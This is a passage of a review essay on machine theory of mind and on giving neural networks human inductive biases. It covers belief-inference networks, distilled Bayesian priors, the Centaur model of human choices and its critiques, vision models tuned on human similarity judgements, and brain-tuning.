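The infant benchmark tests expectations about goals but not about beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to infer both, using simulated pedestrians. Their map has 24 destinations in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each agent has stable preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. Every place is open, so the only mistake an agent can make is to believe that one is closed. For each trip, the agent picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route.

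The network trained on 2,040 trips by 15 agents. To predict where an agent is going, it uses ten of the agent's other trips, five recent trips and the part of the current path it has seen so far. One output estimates how much the agent likes each destination, and another gives the probability that the agent believes each place is open. The main sign of a false belief is a change in habits, such as when someone stops going to a café they often visited. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two outputs and a summary of the current path. Everything the network has learned from past trips therefore reaches the prediction through the two outputs, so researchers can edit a belief or a desire and see how the prediction changes.

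After seeing half the path, the network predicted the right destination 36.3 per cent of the time. An informed Bayesian planner, which used inverse planning and the agent's past destinations, scored 34.8 per cent, a difference of about seven trips out of 480. The planner did better for agents that were not in the training data, scoring 40.4 per cent to the network's 36.1. With the whole path visible, the network scored 55.6 per cent and the planner 93.1.

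That last gap is odd, because by then the agent is standing at its destination. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages its information over every step of the path, which reduces the weight of the final position. The planner adds up the evidence from each step and has a built-in assumption that agents take short routes. So the network's worst result comes from how it processes a path and has little to do with beliefs or desires.

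It is also unclear whether separate outputs improve prediction. When agents had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training, the network scored 34.4 per cent halfway through the path. A version trained in the same way on beliefs and desires, but not required to predict through them, scored 28.5 per cent. In a separate check with five training runs of each, the unrestricted version scored higher, at 25.3 per cent compared with 19.6. Doering and colleagues therefore present the ability to edit beliefs and desires as the main advantage of their design.

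### How well the network detected false beliefs

Overall, 76.1 per cent of the network's answers about whether an agent thought a place was open were right. This sounds good, but agents believed about 86 per cent of places were open, so always answering "open" would have done better. Doering and colleagues therefore rely on F1, which combines precision P (the share of places marked as believed closed that really were) and recall R (the share of places believed closed that the network found):

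F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The network detected some false beliefs, but not many, with an F1 of 33.3 per cent. Always answering "open" would score zero because it finds no false beliefs, so a better baseline is always answering "closed", which would score about 24 per cent.

Doering and colleagues blame the shortage of examples, noting that F1 on test trips rose from 39 to 52 per cent when they made false beliefs more common. Much of that rise would have happened anyway, because always answering "closed" scores 46 per cent when about 30 per cent of places are believed closed. The additional false beliefs may have helped, but the change in F1 is weak evidence that they did.

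Editing the outputs revealed a similar weakness. When the researchers replaced an agent's desires with a liking for one other category, that category's probability rose by about 34 percentage points on average. But when they changed the belief output to mark the agent's actual destination as closed, the destination's probability fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new agents. It should have fallen to zero, because agents in the simulation never set out for a place they think is closed.

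### Why prediction may not require beliefs

Doering and colleagues also trained a version with no belief output. Its accuracy at predicting destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full network's. Removing the desire output instead made the predictions much worse.

Part of the reason is that beliefs rarely mattered in this simulation. On average, an agent wrongly believed that 3.25 of the 24 places were closed. If it liked all 24 equally, this would change its destination on only about one trip in seven. Even then, the first half of its path often hints at where it is going, so a network can predict most trips from habits and direction alone. The belief estimates may also have been too inaccurate to be useful. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and both may be right.

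Training for prediction rewards a network for representing beliefs only when doing so reduces its errors. In Doering and colleagues' network, F1 for false beliefs reached 40.4 per cent early in training, then declined as the network got better at predicting destinations, even though the training included the correct beliefs and gave them extra weight. Training without the correct beliefs would have rewarded the network even less for representing beliefs.

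This matters for the proposal because people are right about most everyday things, such as where their keys are and which shops are open. A network trained on a huge record of ordinary behaviour could predict it very well by assuming that everyone knows the facts, and fail only in the rare cases where someone is mistaken. The identifiability problem makes this worse, since someone who never visits a café may dislike it or may wrongly think it has closed. More data of the same kind would add few cases where the network's assumption leads to a wrong prediction. The network might learn more from a smaller dataset that deliberately includes many mistaken people.

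ToMnet's results support this idea to some extent, since an agent's limited view often affected its next move. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Its network learned to predict others' intentions and actions more accurately, and earlier in training, when it learned to attribute beliefs at the same time. The benefit was larger when the behaviour depended on beliefs. So the result from the pedestrian simulation probably doesn't mean that beliefs are useless for prediction in general.

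### Where belief labels could come from

Training a network directly to output an agent's beliefs requires labels that record what the agent actually believed. These are easy to get in a simulation, because the programmer chooses the beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their artificial agents to report where they thought each object was, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. Recordings of people don't include such labels. Without them, researchers also can't check whether a network has inferred a belief or only found a pattern of movement that tends to go with it.

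Desires are easier to label than beliefs, since the places people choose to visit give some indication of what they want. Doering and colleagues suggest using public announcements to label beliefs. Suppose a transport company announces at three o'clock that a station has closed. Someone who walks to the station at four probably hasn't heard, while someone who changes route soon after the announcement probably has. Either guess could be wrong about a particular person, who might be going to the station to meet a friend, but the labels may be good enough across thousands of people. The same events could test a trained network. If researchers edit its belief output to "closed", its predicted routes should change as real routes did after the announcement.

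Another source of labels is the learner's own beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that people have some access to their own mental states, though this information may be biased and noisy. Bianco and colleagues applied this idea to a learner that acts in a world it can only partly see. It observes how its own beliefs lead to its decisions and uses this experience to learn to attribute beliefs to others. It still benefited when the agents it watched had different bodies from its own. But the usefulness of these labels depends on how closely the learner resembles the agents it watches. For example, a robot with a perfect memory would get little practice at recognising that someone has forgotten where they left their keys.

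## Building human priors into small networks

A network trained only on records of human behaviour has to learn every regularity from those records. Researchers who already have a theory of what people assume can build that theory into the network first. They write the theory as a Bayesian model and distil its prior by training the network on tasks sampled from the model until it generalises as the model does. They then use records of human behaviour only to correct the theory where it is wrong.

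### How a network can copy a prior

Training repeats four steps over many thousands of tasks.

1. Sample a rule from the Bayesian model's prior, so that more probable rules come up more often.
2. Sample a few examples that follow the rule.
3. Give the network the examples, but not the rule, and ask it about a new case.
4. Adjust the network's weights to make the right answer more probable.

Suppose a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100. It either always picks at random from the 50 even numbers or always picks at random from the 10 multiples of 10, and the two rules are equally likely. Its first number is 60. The even rule produces 60 with probability 1/50 and the multiples-of-10 rule with probability 1/10, so the probability that the program follows the even rule is (1/50) / (1/50 + 1/10), or 1/6. Only the even rule allows 52, so the probability that the program could produce 52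 is also 1/6.

The network gets the same answer from frequencies. In 6,000 training tasks, about 3,000 follow each rule. The number 60 comes up first in about 60 of the even tasks and 300 of the others, and 52 is allowed in 60 of these 360. The network's penalty for each answer is −ln of the probability it gave to the right one. If it gives 52 a probability of q in these tasks, its average penalty is

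−(1/6) ln q − (5/6) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 1/6. The network learns to give the Bayesian answer, although nobody has calculated the probability of either rule.

With two rules the calculation is easy, but a model of grammar or logic may have infinitely many. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proved that the shortcut works in general. The average penalty equals a constant plus the average gap between the network's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones, so reducing the penalty narrows the gap. The researcher only needs to be able to sample from the prior. In several of the paper's tests, the trained network was more than 200 times faster than standard approximation methods.

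The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best weights, and it covers only tasks that the prior could have produced. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) studied this limit for networks that fit smooth curves to data in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They constructed a transformer whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. But it is harder for a network to handle many more examples than it had in training, and networks without a particular kind of normalisation failed to do so.

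### A prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths distilled a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Their Bayesian model builds each language from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces, choosing between them or repeating one. Repeating AB gives AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English chains phrases in "under the vase on the table in the library". Another form of repetition nests the copies inside each other, giving AB, AABB and AAABBB. The model assigns higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. Linguistic theory inspired the operations, so the prior contains scientists' ideas about language and no behavioural data.

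They started from Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian learner but had to change its operations, because 94.4 per cent of the 10,000 languages they sampled from the original prior contained only one string. A network would learn very little from such samples, although a prior like this can still be good for choosing between explanations of given data.

McCoy and Griffiths looked for good starting weights instead of having the network learn each language from examples in its input. In each round, they copied the current starting weights, trained the copy briefly on one language, and tested it on new strings from that language. They then adjusted the original weights so that a copy would do better next time. After 25,000 languages, they tested the network on 56 others. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times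 as many. It also learned each language in at most five minutes, while the Bayesian learner took from one minute to seven days.

The gain on English was much smaller. The training text was 8.6 million words parents had said to their children, which is too much for the Bayesian learner. The usual measure is perplexity, where a score of 20 means the network is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The network with the distilled prior scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, an improvement of about half a per cent.

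A prior should matter less as training data grows, so McCoy and Griffiths also trained networks on smaller portions of the text, down to one sixty-fourth. The distilled prior often helped substantially and never did much harm. But it helped most in small networks with little data and in large networks with a lot of data, so its benefit did not simply shrink as data increased.

Another test of grammar used pairs of sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room is blue" and "The book was on the chair in the room is blue". The network with the prior usually handled long chains of phrases better. On one set of plausible sentences, this strength accounted for its whole advantage. Without the items about repeated structures, it scored 73.1 per cent and the ordinary network scored 73.3 per cent.

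### Whether the network learned the intended prior

A network can learn faster after this training without having acquired the prior the researchers intended. McCoy and Griffiths checked for this by removing operations from the Bayesian model. When they removed repetition, the resulting network needed more examples to learn languages that use repetition, as expected. The results on English were less clear, because all the networks with a distilled prior assigned a higher probability to repetition in sentences than the ordinary network did, even when the operation that was supposed to cause this had been removed.

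Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network learns useful mechanisms, such as a way to count, rather than a preference for simple languages. They trained networks on 5,000 languages, and favouring simple or complex ones made no real difference. Training on a single language could help just as much if it required something like counting. A similar type of network that can't count got no benefit. Goodale and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for counters, but their explanation also fits the results of removing repetition, since a network trained without nested strings gets less practice at counting.

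Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, found a further problem, which is that the original comparison with the Bayesian learner considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. For the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, the network got a perfect score after training on 1,000 strings, the longest of which had 16 As. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and training on a hundred times as much data raised this only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be right at any length. Strings with more than 38 As make up only about one in five million, so these errors hardly affect ordinary prediction, but they show that the network learned only an approximation of the rule.

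The network's success also depended on stopping training early. McCoy and Griffiths made between 6 and 15 passes through each language's training strings. When Well and colleagues trained for longer, the network got better at the strings it had seen and worse at new ones. A Bayesian prior loses influence as new data arrive, but rereading the same ten strings does not weaken it. Well and colleagues conclude that the method provides a favourable starting point, not a prior. But such a starting point is still an inductive bias. The tenfold saving is real, but the bias behind it is probably narrower and less durable than the one the researchers wrote down.

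Starting weights can hold a surprising amount of structure. Abigail Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, trained transformers to learn sequences that alternate between two numbers, such as 5 42 5 42. Transformers with meta-learned starting weights reached a perfect score of 1.00 after one update, while ordinary transformers reached only 0.062 after five. The researchers then took the weights of a network that had learned to alternate 1 and 5, added those for 2 and 6, and subtracted those for 2 and 5. The resulting network alternated 1 and 6 without being trained to. So the starting weights had organised learning around the two numbers that vary, at least in this simple family of tasks.

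### Borrowing a bias from human descriptions

Another way to give a network a human bias is to have it predict how people describe a task. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, with four-by-four grids of red and white tiles. People produced the grids first. Each person saw a grid with one tile covered and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had generated the grid. The next person got the result with a different tile covered. After many rounds, the grids reflected what people expect patterns to look like. For comparison, the researchers trained a network to imitate these guesses and used it to generate a second set of grids in the same way. The two sets had similar statistics, such as the number of red tiles.

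In the test, a player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on human-made grids than on machine-made ones. An artificial agent trained on the human-made grids did better on the machine-made ones, which it had never encountered. The agent didn't acquire people's bias even though people's choices had shaped every grid it trained on, which is a warning for the proposal.

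Kumar and colleagues then trained agents to predict a description of the hidden grid while playing. Each description was a list of numbers that a language model had produced from the words. The table shows which grids each agent did better on.

| What the agent also learned to predict | Better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made grids |
| The grid itself | No significant difference |
| Synthetic descriptions listing the position of every red tile | Machine-made grids |
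| Descriptions written by people | Human-made grids |
| Programs that draw the grid from basic moves | No significant difference |
| Programs that can also reuse patterns found in other grids | Human-made grids |

Human descriptions made the agent better on human-made grids and worse on the others, while synthetic descriptions improved its play on both. This is probably because people use abstract ideas such as "a U shape", whereas the synthetic text only listed coordinates. The programs in the last row support this explanation, since they had the same effect as the human descriptions without using any human words. Kumar and colleagues accept that synthetic descriptions might work as well if they contained the right abstractions, but someone would have to think of them.

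The human data that made the difference were therefore language, encoded by a model trained on text. This is evidence that a network can acquire a human bias from human data, but it supports using text more than using recorded behaviour.

### Correcting a prior with behaviour

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) present a two-stage method, Bayesian distillation with Behavioral Tuning (BBT). They first distill a prior into a transformer with 30 million parameters by training it to copy a Bayesian model, then fine-tune it on people's answers. They keep the version that best predicts a separate set of answers, so the network moves away from the Bayesian model only as far as doing so improves its predictions.

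The main example is the number game, devised by Joshua Tenenbaum. People see a few numbers produced by a hidden program and say which others it is likely to produce. The Bayesian model considers 5,084 hypotheses, including even numbers, multiples, powers, numbers with the same last digit, and intervals such as 50 to 60. It assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows, so a number that fits two rules is stronger evidence for the rule that allows fewer numbers.

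Suppose the program produces 66 and 78. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers up to 100, so these two examples are (50/16)², or nearly ten, times as likely if the program picks from multiples of 6 as they are if it picks from even numbers. The Bayesian model gives multiples of 6 a probability of 0.53 and even numbers 0.05. Most people don't notice the multiples of 6, or don't find them convincing. After fine-tuning, the network's answers looked like those of a learner that gives even numbers a probability of 0.46.

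The human data covered 255 sets of example numbers. Lake and colleagues used 178 for fine-tuning, 26 to choose which version to keep, and 51 for the final test. People judged every number from 1 to 100 for each set, so the 178 fine-tuning sets provided 17,800 questions. The table compares predictions with the share of people who said yes on the 51 test sets. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

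| Model | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 | 0.302 |
| Network with the distilled prior only | 0.65 | 0.307 |
| Network trained on behaviour only | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Bayesian model with its prior fitted to behaviour | 0.67 | 0.301 |
| Bayesian model with its prior and likelihoods fitted | 0.78 | 0.166 |
| BBT | 0.81 | 0.153 |

Distillation worked almost perfectly here, with a correlation of 0.997 between the network's answers and the Bayesian model's. The network trained on behaviour alone had the lowest correlation, but its typical error was smaller than the Bayesian model's. It had apparently learned roughly how often people say yes, but had learned less well which numbers they say yes to.

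Fitting only the Bayesian model's prior to the behavioural data barely helped. Fitting the likelihoods as well, so that each rule could produce some numbers more often than others, gave about four-fifths of BBT's improvement by the study's main measure. The original model's largest error was therefore probably in its likelihoods, not in how it ranked the rules. Most of the gain also didn't require a neural network, although fitting a Bayesian model directly is usually impractical.

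BBT still missed some human habits. When the program produced 8, 80 and 48, people also thought it likely to produce the other numbers in the 80s, which the network did not predict.

### Three other tasks

Lake and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other tasks. In one, people learned logical rules such as "the largest blue object in the set". In another, younger and older adults sorted eight objects into two categories by trial and error. In the last, people learned invented words that stood for colours or for ways of arranging them, and then followed new instructions. The scores below are log-likelihoods. A higher score (closer to zero) means the model gave more probability to the answers people gave. Scores are comparable only within a row.

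| Task | Bayesian model | Distilled prior only | Behaviour only | BBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Logical rules | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Sorting objects | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Invented instructions | Not calculated | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

The instructions task is the clearest example of how little behavioural data can be enough. Fine-tuning used answers from 166 people, who each followed only a few new instructions, and the test used other people and different rules. The fine-tuned network picked up some human mistakes but got their proportions wrong. Giving one colour for each word accounted for 24.4 per cent of people's errors, 10.4 per cent of errors by the network with only the distilled prior, and 44.4 per cent of BBT's.

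Some evidence suggests that the corrections also carry over to new cases. Most logical rules in the test had appeared in the fine-tuning data, but on the 11 that had not, BBT still beat the network with only the distilled prior. In the sorting task, a network fine-tuned on one laboratory's data predicted people in a later study almost as well as one fine-tuned on that study's own data (−5,331 against −5,299).

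### What the behaviour added

In all four tasks, the network trained on behaviour alone predicted people worst. Modest amounts of behavioural data corrected an existing prior but didn't create one. But Lake and colleagues point out that with enough human answers, a network can learn from them directly. The prior can also come from text instead of a Bayesian model, as it does in Centaur.

It is less clear how much the content of the distilled prior mattered. The network trained on behaviour alone had no earlier training, so it lacked both the distilled prior and practice at learning rules from examples. A better control would distil a prior clearly unlike people's, then apply the same fine-tuning. This is worth checking because Goodale and colleagues found that a preference for complex languages helped as much as a preference for simple ones. Lake and colleagues suggest comparing rival priors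 in future work.

BBT was designed to predict people, so it does best on the test of whether a network picks the same rule as people when several fit. For example, it favours even numbers over multiples of 6, as people do. Kumar and colleagues' agents also became more human-like, but the test there was which grids were easier for them.

There is little sign that training on human behaviour made the networks learn faster. BBT can answer after one or a few examples, but so can the network with only the distilled prior. On the logical rules, both were right 69 per cent of the time. On the invented instructions, the network made far more mistakes after fine-tuning, because it had learned to copy people's mistakes. Only McCoy and Griffiths measured a large reduction in the number of examples needed, and their prior came from linguistic theory.

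None of these studies shows that human behaviour gives a network a bias that transfers to a different kind of task. Lake and colleagues tested new people, new rules and a new laboratory, but fine-tuned a separate network for each kind of task. Moving from formal languages to English was a larger change, and the average gain there was half a per cent.

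## Tuning large models on human choices, perceptual judgements and brain recordings

Large language models already have a prior from text, so researchers can fine-tune them on human data directly. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur this way from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

### How Centaur was trained and tested

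The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as text, starting with the instructions and then describing each round. In a slot-machine game, for example, one line might describe a participant pressing L and getting 84 points. Fine-tuning left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training error, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how psychologists word instructions. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

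Binz and colleagues trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants, then tested on the remaining participants and on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table gives each model's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) and the corresponding typical probability that the model assigned to what the person did.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
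| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot machines with three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships of the original game. Psych-101 had no three-option slot machines, though it had games with more options, and it had no logical reasoning problems. Centaur also predicted people well in six more kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

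Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. But each cognitive model had to use one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately. In the three-option game, the cognitive model used parameters from a two-option game and did little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Centaur's lead in that game therefore reflects the cognitive model's poor transfer as much as Centaur's own performance.

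### What the choices added to the text

Before any fine-tuning, Llama was almost as good as the cognitive models. It had learned a lot from text about how people behave in experiments. The question is what fine-tuning on the ten million choices added.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. With enough added weights, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of new people in familiar experiments as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. The eight models they compared most closely differed by only 0.028 in log-likelihood on familiar experiments, but by 0.244 on eighteen new ones, where the larger models did better. On familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the best model that wasn't fine-tuned, but only three did on the new ones.

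A small model can learn how people behave in 160 particular experiments, but generalising beyond them seems to depend on what a larger model has already learned from text. Adding more participants helped less and less. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more, but they didn't test this.

Centaur's fine-tuning does improve its predictions on new tasks, though the gain is small. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger collection with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Fine-tuning improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

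Binz and colleagues' main finding was that models get worse at predicting people when developers train them to follow instructions and reason correctly. This training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In the Qwen family, the resulting loss in accuracy grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The finding bears on the proposal's first claim, that text lacks something, because models may learn some of what assistants get wrong about people from text and then lose it in later training. This may partly explain why GPT-4o, an assistant, predicted such rational choices between gambles in Liu and colleagues' tests.

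Behavioural data may have a clearer advantage when the aim is to predict a particular person. In Psych-201, telling models a person's age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores barely changed their predictions for that person. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another, using 261,551 decisions collected from 591 people who each did several tasks. When the model predicted choices between slot machines from behaviour in an unrelated kind of task, it gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of 46 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Centaur. This modest gain depended on the model being given that same person's earlier choices.

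### Whether Centaur reads the experiment

People's choices follow patterns (many people repeat their last choice, for instance), so a model could predict them fairly well without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even with no description of the task.

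Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks when given only the choices, and on all four in the other two conditions. It did better with the original text, however, so it was making some use of the context.

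The order to answer J is probably the weakest test, although it sounds like the most damaging. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that order, and the record of their earlier rounds showed them pressing other keys. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person is plainly not following. Removing the instructions also removes less information than it seems to, because the description of each round reveals most of the rules. In a gardening game, for example, one line tells the participant how many points they would have got by planting the tree.

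Oh and Gobet ran a more thorough version on 27 experiments, using eight of their own models. They measured how much of what a model had learned survived each change:

R = (ln k − score after the change) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the score from guessing. R is 1 if the model's score does not worsen and 0 if the model does no better than chance. With two options, for example, a model whose score worsens from 0.493 to 0.525 has an R of 0.84.

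That was the average result when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of each round with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the choices left, it was −0.26, meaning the models did worse than guessing. Across a broad set of experiments, the models relied heavily on what participants saw and were told. Xie and Zhu's result holds for some tasks but doesn't seem to be typical.

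### Letting Centaur play by itself

In most of these tests, the model is given everything a person has done so far and predicts only the next choice, which can hide large failures. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines, choosing the left one 55 times and then the right one 45 times because the left has stopped paying. A rule that people always repeat their last choice predicts 98 of the last 99 rounds correctly. But if the rule is used to generate every choice after the first, it never switches to the right machine.

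In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play in this way, with its own choices fed back to it. When the better machine changed halfway through, Centaur adapted weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted choices less accurately but adapted more like the standard learning model that supplied the comparison data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur kept using old rules far more often than people do.

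Binz and colleagues ran similar tests in the original paper and got better results. In a slot-machine game that varies how many rounds remain, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game but measured how often players chose the better machine. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't show this effect. The two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile, even though a model can earn as much as people without playing like them.

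The card-sorting and switching results matter more than all the prediction scores for judging whether human data improve learning, because both games require a player to learn from feedback. Training on ten million human choices did not give Centaur a human-like ability to do this, and may even have made it worse at the switching game. These results come from two tasks, one of which used simulated data for comparison, so it would be worth testing more tasks.

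### Experiments turned into words

Centaur can only handle experiments that have been turned into text. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that Centaur's developers never gave these written versions to people. In the original go/no-go task, for instance, participants react to signals on a screen under time pressure, while Centaur reads a description of what happened. Nobody knows whether people would behave the same way if they read the description instead. This could be tested quite cheaply. Until someone does so, Centaur's success shows only that it can predict the record of an experiment, which is a little different from taking part in one.

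In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that Centaur isn't general at all. They define a task to include the procedure used to carry it out. Centaur always reads some text and predicts the next piece, so under this definition all 160 experiments count as one task.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition seems too strict. Oh and Gobet found that shuffling the earlier rounds hardly affected the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and the order of rounds carried no information. Shuffling did affect predictions in another experiment, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. So a network that always predicts text can still handle different tasks differently.

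### Prediction without a mechanism

Cognitive scientists have objected most strongly to the idea that Centaur explains anything. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that it lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it. This correlation is useful, but it doesn't mean that Centaur has a limited memory capacity or needs time to think.

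*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) adds that the results may not be unique to Centaur. On one of Centaur's central tasks, other language models that could look up a description of the task fit human behaviour almost as closely, without being fine-tuned on that behaviour.

Marcel Binz, Centaur's lead author, has conceded part of this. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan said that the field's goal is understanding, not prediction. Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet offer a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Centaur's authors had not answered questions about a newer critique.

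In the original Centaur paper, researchers used the model as a benchmark to improve a simpler one. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. A language model generated the hypothesis that they count the positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert. This fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes followed a better expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the resulting simple model fitted as well as Centaur. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes this approach further by using Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories, then testing them on ten human experiments. Centaur can help researchers find where their explanations fail, although it is not an explanation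 itself.

### Reshaping vision models with odd-one-out judgements

Vision research provides a more direct test of whether human data improve learning. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used judgements from a collection called THINGS, in which people saw three pictures of objects and picked the odd one out. If someone shown a cat, a dog and a car picks the car, this implies that they see the cat and the dog as the most similar pair.

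A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, from which one can calculate how similar it treats any two pictures. The usual way to turn these similarities into a prediction is

P(car is the odd one out) = exp(s(cat, dog)) / [exp(s(cat, dog)) + exp(s(cat, car)) + exp(s(dog, car))]

If the similarity s is 3 for the cat and dog and 1 for each of the other pairs, the probability is 0.79. Training adjusts the similarities to make people's actual answers more probable.

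THINGS has millions of judgements but covers fewer than two thousand kinds of object. Training a large model on so few pictures could easily damage what it has already learned. Muttenthaler and colleagues avoided this in three steps.

1. They took a strong vision model, froze its weights, and trained a small additional layer on the human judgements. This became the teacher.
2. The teacher made odd-one-out judgements about a much larger and more varied set of pictures, standing in for people.
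3. They trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

The students agreed with people more often, including on new judgements ranging from broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, to fine ones. They also became better at learning new categories from very few pictures, and more robust when test pictures differed from those in training. One would want both of these effects from a better inductive bias, and neither involves predicting people.

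The students probably learned few new facts about objects from the human judgements. In an earlier study, *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues only stretched and rotated a model's existing representations to fit people's judgements. Learning from few examples improved when they changed the broad arrangement of the representations but preserved the fine distinctions between similar pictures. Disturbing those distinctions harmed performance. The judgements seem to help a model learn which of the features it already has matter most.

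Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* They fine-tuned vision models on people's judgements of which of two pictures looked more like a third. The models got better at counting objects, estimating depth and dividing pictures into regions, and mostly kept their performance on other tasks.

This is the best evidence so far for the proposal's third claim, that training on human data can give a network a bias that helps on new tasks. The main doubt is that copying any strong teacher might improve the student models, so the relevant comparison is with students of the same teacher before it learned from people. Still, the earlier study also found gains when it changed a model without using a separate teacher. All these tests are limited to vision, though, and the judgements are answers to a question researchers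 chose, unlike a recording of everyday life.

### Training on brain recordings

A choice reveals only the end of a mental process, while a brain recording may capture some of what happens on the way. To train on one, researchers usually add a second term to the network's training error:

total error = error on the task + λ × mismatch with the brain

The number λ sets how much the brain data count. One way to measure the mismatch is to predict each measured response from the network's internal activity with a linear formula and add up the squared errors. Another is to check whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network.

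In *Improving semantic understanding in speech language models via brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2025) tuned speech models on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which track changes in blood oxygen, from people listening to stories. The tuned models matched new recordings better in brain regions that process meaning, relied less on the sound of speech, and did better on tasks that require understanding speech. Scrambling the recordings provides a control because it keeps the extra training but breaks the link between each moment of the story and the brain's response to it.

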